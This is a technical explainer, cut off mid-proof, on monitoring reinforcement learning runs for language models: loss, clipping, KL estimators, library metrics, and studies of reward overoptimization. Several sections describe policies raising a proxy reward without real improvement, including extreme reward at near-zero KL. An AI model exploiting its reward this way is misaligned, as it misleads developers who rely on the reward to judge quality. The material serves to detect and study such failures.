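# Monitoring the health of reinforcement learning runs for language models

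## What a training run logs and what each number means

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of many language models. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring system rates each response, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, for which OpenAI used a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to predict how highly people would rate a text. Developers have since applied reinforcement learning to mathematical reasoning and programming, where a program that checks the answer or runs the code can replace the reward model. Either kind of score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and a model can learn to raise it without getting better at the task.

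A run can take thousands of updates. At each one, the training software logs dozens of numbers, which engineers plot as curves to look for signs of trouble. The worst outcome is collapse, a fall in the model's real performance from which the run does not recover without intervention. Reading the curves requires knowing where each number comes from, because several have nearly identical names but measure different things. The loss, which people used to ordinary machine learning look at first, carries almost no information about whether the model is improving.

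### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Most runs keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference policy, to measure how much training has changed the model.

1. An inference engine, software built for fast text generation, samples responses from the policy. Each sampled response is a rollout.
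2. The reward model or checking program scores the rollouts.
3. The trainer converts scores into advantages. An advantage is how much better a response or token did than expected, so it can be negative.
4. The trainer changes the weights to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and it limits the size of the change by clipping.
5. The inference engine receives the new weights, and the loop starts again with fresh prompts.

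The fourth step rests on one relation. If $a_t$ is the token sampled at position $t$, $s_t$ the text before it, $A_t$ its advantage and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, the weights move in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the token more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the update along that direction.

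### PPO and GRPO

Sampling is slow, so trainers like to get more than one update out of each batch; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives one to four gradient steps as common practice. After the first step, though, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the importance ratio, the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, meaning the policy as it stood when the batch was sampled:

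$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" forces the ratio into a band around 1 and $\varepsilon$, the clip range, is usually 0.2. The minimum is there to remove the incentive for going too far. Take a token with a positive advantage whose probability has already risen by half. Its ratio is 1.5, the clipped term holds it at 1.2, and since that term is now a constant, the token adds nothing more to the gradient. Lambert works through all six combinations of advantage sign and ratio (below, inside or above the band) and finds a zero gradient in only two of them: positive advantage with the ratio above the band, and negative advantage with the ratio below it. In the other four, including the two where a token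 has moved far in the wrong direction, the ordinary gradient still applies.

PPO gets its advantages from a critic, another copy of the language model that learns to predict, at every token, the reward still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction, so each token gets its own advantage. The critic adds a large model to hold in memory and train, and it has its own loss.

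Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but puts the penalty for drifting from the reference policy directly into the loss, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward.

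The division by the standard deviation has consequences for anyone reading the advantage statistics. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the group has eight responses. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38, so a lone success receives a much harder push. And if all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group is unanimous: every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt teaches the model nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, which implementers avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, $10^{-8}$ in the pseudocode of the training library Swift.)

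### Four distributions that logs confuse

At any moment, a run involves four probability distributions over the next token, and most of the confusing log entries compare two of them.

The reference policy stays fixed for the whole run, while the current policy changes with every gradient step. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the KL divergence between the two policies gives the total drift since training began. Logs that distinguish between KL terms call this one something like "KL to reference."

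The importance ratio and the update KL both compare the current policy with the old policy, which changes once per batch. The update KL measures the size of a single step. A run can have a small update KL at every step and still end up far from where it started, because small steps in the same direction add up.

The fourth distribution is the sampling engine's version of the old policy. The weights are the same, but inference engines and training frameworks use different numerical precision and low-level code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This difference is called the training–inference discrepancy. According to Lambert, careful implementations recompute the old probabilities with the training code, which keeps the discrepancy out of the importance ratio. If a library uses the engine's recorded probabilities instead, the ratio differs from 1 even before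 the optimizer updates the weights.

The training library AReaL logs the two comparisons as separate ratios, one for the policy update and one for the mismatch with the sampler. AReaL's *Diagnosing RL Performance* says the first ratio should equal exactly 1 when each batch has only one minibatch, and so produces a single update. A deviation in that setting cannot come from learning. The guide notes that such deviations are common in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

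Documentation sometimes confuses the old policy with the reference policy. The metric list for twinkle-kit, another library, describes the average old log-probability as the one "under reference policy". Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes clipping as a guard against straying from the reference policy, although the formula beside that explanation has the old policy in the denominator. A reader who accepts these descriptions could wrongly conclude that a low clip fraction means little total drift.

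### Four tokens at a clip range of 0.2

The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose ratio falls outside the allowed band. For $N$ tokens,

$$\text{clip fraction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\rho_t - 1| > \varepsilon\,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some algorithms compute one ratio per response, and then the fraction counts responses.

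A small invented batch shows how it behaves. GRPO has sampled two responses of two tokens each to one prompt, one correct and one wrong, so the advantages are +1 and −1. After a gradient step the probabilities look like this:

| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Advantage | Inside 0.8–1.2? | Next gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct response | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | no | zero |
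| 2, correct response | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | +1 | no | raises probability |
| 3, wrong response | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −1 | yes | lowers probability |
| 4, wrong response | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | −1 | no | lowers probability |

Tokens 2 and 4 moved the wrong way because all tokens share the same weights, and changing one token's probability changes the others'. Three of the four ratios lie outside the band, so the clip fraction is 0.75. The mean ratio is 1.05, so an engineer who watched only the mean would think the update was very small.

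The sample code in Lambert counts more narrowly, recording a token as clipped only when the objective uses the clipped term, which depends on the sign of the advantage. By this count only token 1 is clipped, and the clip fraction drops to 0.25. The broader count measures how many tokens' probabilities changed a lot, while Lambert's measures how much of the batch has stopped contributing to the gradient. Both are reasonable, but a threshold taken from a library that uses one will mislead when applied to the other.

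Token entropy measures how undecided the policy is about the next token. At one position it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t),$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, and the log normally shows the average over all sampled positions. If the policy puts everything on one token, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely candidates give $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

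The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector. With $g_j$ the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $j$,

$$\lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

Trainers usually cap the gradient norm. If it exceeds a limit, often 1.0, they scale down the whole gradient so that its norm equals the limit before updating the weights. People also call this clipping, but it is separate from clipping the probability ratio.

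### Why the policy loss does not measure progress

When a model learns from fixed example texts, its loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to those texts. Because the texts stay the same, a lower loss later means a better fit. Von Csefalvay reasonably says in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a blog series on monitoring, that the loss curve in this setting covers almost everything one needs to know about whether learning is happening.

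The policy loss is the PPO or GRPO objective with its sign reversed, and its value does not measure how well the model performs. At the first gradient step on a batch, every probability ratio equals 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group by construction, so if each response counts equally, the loss is zero whether the model solved one problem in eight or seven in eight. The loss is also zero at this step in the many PPO implementations that rescale each batch of advantages to mean zero. In both cases the model can still learn, because the optimizer uses only the gradient, which is not zero.

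Many libraries weight each token equally instead, so the loss also depends on response lengths, which can move it for reasons unrelated to quality. If the correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and the wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −1, the loss at the first step is −(100 − 300)/400, or +0.5. If the lengths are swapped, it is −0.5. A downward trend in this loss may mean only that correct responses are getting longer relative to wrong ones.

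Each batch also contains new responses from a changed policy, so different points on the loss curve are measured on different data. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for an older version of its training library, warns that the loss can fluctuate while performance improves, and recommends looking first at the mean reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. The company's newer *PPO Trainer* page describes the average policy loss as "indicating how well the policy is performing", but the way the loss is calculated supports the FAQ.

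The numbers in a log can be sorted by what they are evidence of. The policy loss, gradient norm, learning rate and critic's loss are optimizer signals, which describe the computation of the update. The critic has a target, so its accuracy can also be judged, usually by explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that it predicts. KL to reference, update KL, token entropy, ratio statistics and response length are distribution signals, which describe how the policy's output is changing, whether or not the change is an improvement. The clip fraction belongs partly to both groups, because the trainer computes it from two distributions but it indicates how much of an update the clip has held back.

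Outcome measures track the quality of the responses. The proxy reward is one, but its drawback is that the run is optimizing it. A held-out evaluation uses prompts and a scoring method that the training reward does not use. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, shows whether the model can still reach a solution. People can also read the samples.

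### What common libraries log by default

By default, the open-source libraries TRL (maintained by Hugging Face), OpenRLHF and verl all set the PPO clip range to 0.2, but they differ a good deal in what they display. The table gives the metric names from the two TRL pages and from verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to the library's settings and metrics, which its maintainers updated in July 2026.

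| Quantity | TRL, PPO | TRL, GRPO | verl |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL to reference | `objective/kl` | `kl`, only with a KL penalty (default: none) | `actor/kl_loss`, only with a KL loss (default: off) |
| Update KL | `policy/approxkl_avg` | not listed | `actor/ppo_kl` |
| Clip fraction | `policy/clipfrac_avg` | `clip_ratio/region_mean` | `actor/pg_clipfrac` |
| Token entropy | `policy/entropy_avg` | `entropy` | `actor/entropy`, only on request (default: off) |
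| Gradient norm | not listed | not listed | `actor/grad_norm` |
| Unanimous groups | not applicable | `frac_reward_zero_std` | not listed |
| Sampler against trainer | not listed | not listed | `training/rollout_probs_diff_*`, only on request (default: off) |

A default GRPO run in TRL therefore shows no drift from the reference policy. Its clip fraction is not much use either. The trainer makes only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 when it is measured and the clip fraction is zero. By default, verl makes one pass over a batch of 1,024 in minibatches of 256, which gives four updates, so the ratio can move away from 1.

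OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* lists policy loss, KL, entropy, reward and advantage statistics, response length and gradient norm among its metrics. With an entropy coefficient of 0, the library logs entropy without using it in training, while `None` turns the calculation off. A KL coefficient of 0 removes the reference model, so the library can no longer measure the policy's drift from it.

Engineers also have to turn on regular evaluation. TRL's PPO configuration sets its evaluation strategy to "no", and verl validates once before training but leaves its testing interval at −1, which disables periodic testing. With these defaults, the outcome measure logged throughout training is the proxy reward.

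TRL's PPO trainer logs two different quantities as entropy. `policy/entropy_avg` uses the full next-token distribution, as in the formula above. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens in each response, then averages over responses. Hugging Face calls this a token-level proxy, but the sum grows with response length. At 0.5 nats per token, a response of 53 tokens, the trainer's default maximum, gives 0.5 for `policy/entropy_avg` and 26.5 for `objective/entropy`. If responses get shorter, `objective/entropy` falls even when the policy's entropy per token stays the same.

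"Clip ratio" is even more ambiguous. In verl, `clip_ratio` sets the clip range, while `response_length/clip_ratio` is the share of responses that reached the length limit. TRL uses `clip_ratio/region_mean` for clipping of the importance ratio and `completions/clipped_ratio` for truncated responses. *Training Metrics*, the guide for another library, RLinf, defines `clipped_ratio` as the average of the ratios after clipping, which would be 1.025 for the four tokens above, and lists `clip_fraction` separately. It also lists policy entropy as `entropy_loss`.

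Lambert's code and twinkle-kit both use `approx_kl` for the update KL, but Lambert's code computes it as half the mean squared difference of log-probabilities, while twinkle-kit uses a different estimator. TRL logs the reward model's score as `objective/scores` and the same score after the KL penalty as `objective/rlhf_reward`, so the first can climb while the second stays flat.

The logged gradient norm may be measured before or after clipping. verl's documentation describes `actor/grad_norm` as the norm after clipping, with a default limit of 1.0. If so, the logged value could never exceed 1, and a gradient fifty times the limit would look the same as one slightly over it. The quickest way to find out what a given installation records is to look for a value above the limit, which would show that the library logs the norm before clipping, regardless of the documentation.

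## KL divergence in OpenAI's summarization experiments

A policy usually raises its proxy reward by moving away from the model it started as, and KL to reference measures how far it has moved. In 2020 and again in 2022, OpenAI researchers measured how real quality changes as KL grows. In both studies, quality rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising.

### Human preference as the policy drifts

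Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. They began by fine-tuning a GPT-3-style model on summaries that the posts' authors had written, and this supervised model served as both the starting point and the reference policy. Paid labelers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which one a labeler would choose, and PPO then trained the policy on the reward

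$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score and $\beta$ the KL coefficient, which was 0.05 in the main runs. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write a given summary, the penalty lowers that summary's score by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The expected value of the logarithm over summaries sampled from the policy is the KL to reference. The researchers wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

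The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with the KL penalty produced summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

To test how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model before quality suffered, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but as optimization increased, human preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. Each result comes from a separate run with its own penalty, so the results don't show how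 a single run changes over time.

The paper includes samples from a policy with a KL of 250. For a post by a 28-year-old who wants to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight samples in the appendix contain the phrase "negatively effecting". If the 250 nats are a total per summary, as in the reward formula, the KL is more than 5 nats per token, because summaries have at most 48 tokens. Each token would then be, on geometric average, at least 180 times as likely under this policy as under the reference policy.

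### A reward model in place of the labelers

Human comparisons are expensive, so a study that relies on them can measure only a few points on the curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true quality of a response. They used the prompts from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows many kinds of written instructions, rather than summarization prompts. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained the policy only on a proxy's score while tracking the gold score.

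They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, the gold score fitted two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

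The score is zero for the initial policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ here is not the KL coefficient. The score rises faster at first when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to decline sooner when $\beta$ is larger. The authors chose the formulas by trying several against the data, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails when the KL divergence is very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they settled on it after seeing data up to about 6 nats and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10.

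For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. If $x = d/d^*$ is the distance relative to the peak, the gold score as a share of its maximum no longer depends on the coefficients. It is $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning and $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n.

| KL, as a multiple of the KL at the peak | Gold score, reinforcement learning | Gold score, best-of-n |
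|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | negative |

Under these formulas, the peak for reinforcement learning is broad. A run that stops at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the possible gain, and one that stops at twice the ideal loses about 8%. At 7.4 times the ideal, the policy is no better than when it started. But nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until they have measured true quality at several points, because the KL curve rises through the peak without any visible change.

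The KL at which quality peaks also varies between projects. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy got larger, so a policy could be optimized further against a larger proxy before its quality declined. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered much less, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, but that is only two sizes.

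Retraining the reward model on fresh samples should also move the peak to a higher KL. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes $d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$. This formula puts the peak at $k$ times the original distance, or $k^2$ times the KL. They assume that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add up, and they did not test the result.

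KL is also a poor way to compare methods. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of only 5.9 nats. PPO needed far more KL for the same gain. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at equal average reward, labelers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good, even though the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to the reward add KL without affecting either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behavior while adding very little KL.

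Later work has mostly found a curve of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and replaced the gold score with the win rate judged by GPT-4. The formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and fall in $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ more firmly than the exact logarithmic form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, the quantity a team with a labeling budget would most like to plan around.

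### The KL penalty worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues turned the KL penalty off in most of their runs. In one set of experiments they varied its coefficient and found that the gold score, their measure of true quality, depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalized run early.

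At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy score with no measurable improvement in the gold score. An engineer comparing two runs at equal KL could therefore prefer the penalized one for its better reward curve, even though the two policies are equally good. The authors caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also observe that PPO's objective limits each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL to the reference policy. They do not know why this seems to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

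### Three ways to estimate KL from samples

The exact KL at one token position is a sum over the whole vocabulary, and it requires both models' full distributions. Training code often stores only the log-probability of the token that the policy sampled, so it has to estimate the KL. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators. Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the samples, $p$ the other one, and $r = p(x)/q(x)$ the ratio of their probabilities for a sampled token $x$ (so $r$ is not a reward here). The target is

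$$\text{KL}[q,p] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[-\log r].$$

The simplest estimator, $k_1 = -\log r$, comes from this definition. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples is the true KL. KL is never negative, but $k_1$ is negative for every token that $p$ makes more likely than $q$ does. The estimate is noisy because large positive and negative values have to cancel.

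Schulman had often used $k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2$ instead, which is never negative. KL belongs to a family of measures of the form $\mathbb{E}_q[f(r)]$ with $f$ convex, and any two smooth members nearly agree for close $p$ and $q$ if their $f$ has the same second derivative at $r = 1$. The second derivative is $1/r^2$ for KL, where $f(r) = -\log r$, and $(1-\log r)/r^2$ for $k_2$. Both equal 1 at $r=1$, so the average of $k_2$ is close to the KL when $p$ and $q$ are close.

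The third estimator, $k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$, removes the bias by adding $r-1$ to $k_1$. The average of $r$ under $q$ is $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)/q(x) = \sum_x p(x) = 1$, so adding $r-1$ doesn't change the mean. Because $\log r$ is never greater than $r-1$, this estimator cannot be negative either.

Schulman tested all three on pairs of normal distributions, with ten million samples each. The bias and standard deviation below are relative to the true KL.

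| Estimator | Can be negative? | Bias at KL 0.005 | Std. deviation at KL 0.005 | Bias at KL 0.5 | Std. deviation at KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log r$ | yes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$ | no | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| $r-1-\log r$ | no | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the small KL, $k_1$ would need about 200 times as many independent samples as $k_3$ to give an equally precise average, because the required number is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

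A calculation with a two-token vocabulary shows the same thing. Suppose the old policy gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and an update changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The samples come from the old policy, so $q$ is the old policy and $r$ is the importance ratio. The true KL is $0.5\log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204$ nats.

| Sampled token | $r$ | $-\log r$ | $\tfrac12(\log r)^2$ | $r-1-\log r$ |
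|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.1823 | 0.0166 | 0.0177 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2231 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Average, half A and half B | | 0.0204 | 0.0208 | 0.0204 |

The second estimator is 1.7% too high and the other two are exact. But in a batch of ten tokens with six A's and four B's, the average of $-\log r$ is −0.0201, while the average of $r-1-\log r$ is 0.0199. The first value is impossible for a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

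If the logged update KL is occasionally slightly negative, the code is therefore probably using $k_1$, and nothing is wrong with the run. But noise averages out over many batches, so if the KL to reference stays negative, the tokens must be coming from a different distribution than the one whose probabilities the code is using. This can happen, for example, when the engine samples at a different temperature.

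*A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) describes using the same three estimators to estimate the KL to reference in language-model training. The samples come from the current policy, so $r$ is the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. Late in a run, the total drift from the reference is much larger than the change from one update, so $k_2$ no longer works well. If the current policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the reference policy gives them 0.01 and 0.99, the true KL is 4.5 nats, but $k_2$ gives 10.6.

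The third estimator is unbiased, but its curve too can jump because of a single sampled token. If a token has probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.9 under the reference policy, then $r = 900$, and $k_3$ is about 892 for that token. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, sampling it once adds 0.09 nats to the average, more than four times a typical value of 0.02.

### The direction of the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so exchanging the two distributions changes the result. For the small update above, the reverse calculation gives 0.0201 instead of 0.0204, a difference too small to notice on a plot. Over a whole run, however, the two directions can give very different values.

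Most runs compute KL to the reference by averaging over the current policy's own samples. This is called the reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is large when the policy writes things that the reference policy would hardly ever write, but it increases little when the policy stops writing things that the reference policy used to write. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by two methods equally often, and after training the policy uses one of them 99% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.64 nats for the entire response. The forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the reference policy's samples, is 1.61 nats, and it goes to infinity if the second method disappears completely. The reverse KL can therefore be low even when the policy has lost much of its variety.

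The usual estimate of the update KL has the opposite order because its samples come from the old policy. One variant of PPO uses both directions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives its objective, which subtracts a penalty on $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ to limit the step and another on $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ to limit the total drift.

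### Nats per token and nats per response

The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its token positions, an identity that Brown and colleagues use to convert between KL per response and KL per token. A drift of 0.02 nats per token therefore adds up to 1 nat over 50 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000. A total of 1 nat would be unremarkable for the Reddit summaries, but a reasoning model that writes 1,000-token answers would reach 20 nats with the same drift per token, so a limit on total KL taken from a summarization run is meaningless for that model unless it is first converted to KL per token.

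The total KL divergence per response also increases with response length. If the average response grows from 400 to 800 tokens while the KL per token stays at 0.02 nats, the total doubles from 8 to 16 nats. Dividing the total by the mean length gives a rough per-token value, which shows whether the policy is choosing different words or only writing more of them.

An average per token has the opposite fault, because it can hide a large change in a few positions. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes this for training without correct answers, where the reward depends on whether a response agrees with the majority of the other responses. Its penalty uses $r-1-\log r$ at every token. A policy that changes its whole chain of reasoning is penalized at each position, while one that only makes its final answer always the same is penalized at the few answer tokens and still gets the reward. The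 paper concludes that the penalty steers the policy toward collapsing the answer alone. For example, suppose the reference policy gives the majority answer a probability of 0.1 and the trained policy gives it with certainty. The KL at that position is 2.3 nats, but averaged over a response of 1,000 tokens that is otherwise unchanged, it is 0.0023, about a tenth of the 0.02 above. Plotting the KL of the answer tokens separately would show the change.

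According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually spread the KL penalty across the tokens and apply the reward model's score at the end of the response. When $\beta$ is high, a long response can therefore accumulate many small penalties before it receives any reward.

### Reading a KL-to-reference curve

In most healthy runs, KL is expected to grow steadily along a curve that bends upward. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run at 2 nats after 100 steps would reach about 8 after 200 and 18 after 300. Plotting the square root of KL turns this curve into a roughly straight line, which makes growth faster than this much easier to see. On an ordinary plot, even the expected growth looks like acceleration. Their runs used PPO with mostly default settings, so for other algorithms the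 straight line is a reasonable first guess rather than a rule.

Steady growth in KL does not mean that the policy is improving, because the over-optimized summaries came from a policy that had gone much further along the same curve. A smoothly growing KL is most useful for deciding when to measure quality some other way. Since the gold score is a function of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, it makes sense to save and evaluate checkpoints at even intervals of $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Even intervals of KL would put too few evaluations early in the rise and too many later. As long as $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ grows linearly with training steps, evaluating every fixed number of steps gives the right spacing.

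A spike can come from the estimator, as with the single token that contributed 892 nats, and the largest per-token value in the batch will usually show whether it did. Longer responses can also cause a spike if the log shows KL summed over tokens. If the update KL jumped at the same step, the optimizer made a large change to the policy, and the next thing to check is whether the KL to the reference comes back down. The reward and length curves help distinguish a harmless jump from the start of a collapse. The next section follows them through a PPO run that collapsed.

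With a KL penalty in the reward, the KL should eventually plateau because the penalized objective has a fixed optimum. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response that scores 0.1 higher than another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, relative to it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL leveled off under the stronger penalties. Some trainers adjust $\beta$ during the run to hold the KL near a target, which flattens the curve by design. Plotting $\beta$ is useful in such runs because a steady rise means that the reward is pushing the policy away from the reference more and more strongly.

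A plateau in KL is more suspicious in a run without a penalty, because nothing is keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The policy may have no more reward to gain, or learning may have stopped for a technical reason. In a run with a penalty, stalled learning can also make the KL fall. When all the responses in each group receive the same reward, the penalty is the only term left in the gradient, so the policy drifts back toward the reference policy and the falling KL looks like improved stability. Shorter responses also lower the total KL per response, and a different mix of prompts can change either measure.

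### Runs without a penalty

When a program checks the answers, there is no learned reward model to exploit, and some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the argument that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. DAPO, a widely used method for this kind of training, has no KL term.

The evidence on how this affects a model is mixed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared GRPO without a KL term, DAPO, and training with a reverse-KL penalty. Pass@k declined significantly in all three, and models trained with the reverse KL or with no KL term also forgot earlier abilities. Training with the forward KL, or with a related symmetric divergence, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the reverse KL also limits what training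 can add, because it keeps the policy within what the reference policy already does. The two-methods example above is consistent with the first paper's results, since the reverse KL hardly penalizes a policy for dropping one of its solutions. On this evidence, restoring the usual reverse-KL penalty would not by itself preserve variety.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when the only reward came at the end of an episode, GRPO collapsed without its KL term, and the error rose during training. The models in those experiments started from scratch and had no reference policy, so the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, measured divergence from the policy that had generated the current batch. It therefore limited the size of each update, not total drift. The experiment supports watching the update KL closely when a trainer reuses each batch several times, but it doesn't show whether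 language models need a penalty for drifting from their starting point.

Teams that drop the KL penalty often lose the KL measurement too, as with the OpenRLHF setting that removes the reference model. They can still calculate the KL to reference by scoring a fixed sample of responses with the original model every few hundred steps. This needs no gradient, and the original model doesn't have to stay in memory during the updates.

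### Extreme rewards at almost no KL

People monitor KL on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model very badly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption can fail, depending on the distribution of the error, which is the difference between the proxy reward and true utility. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds it and whose KL to the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

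The proof raises the probability of getting a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. The average reward then rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$. The KL cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(t)},$$

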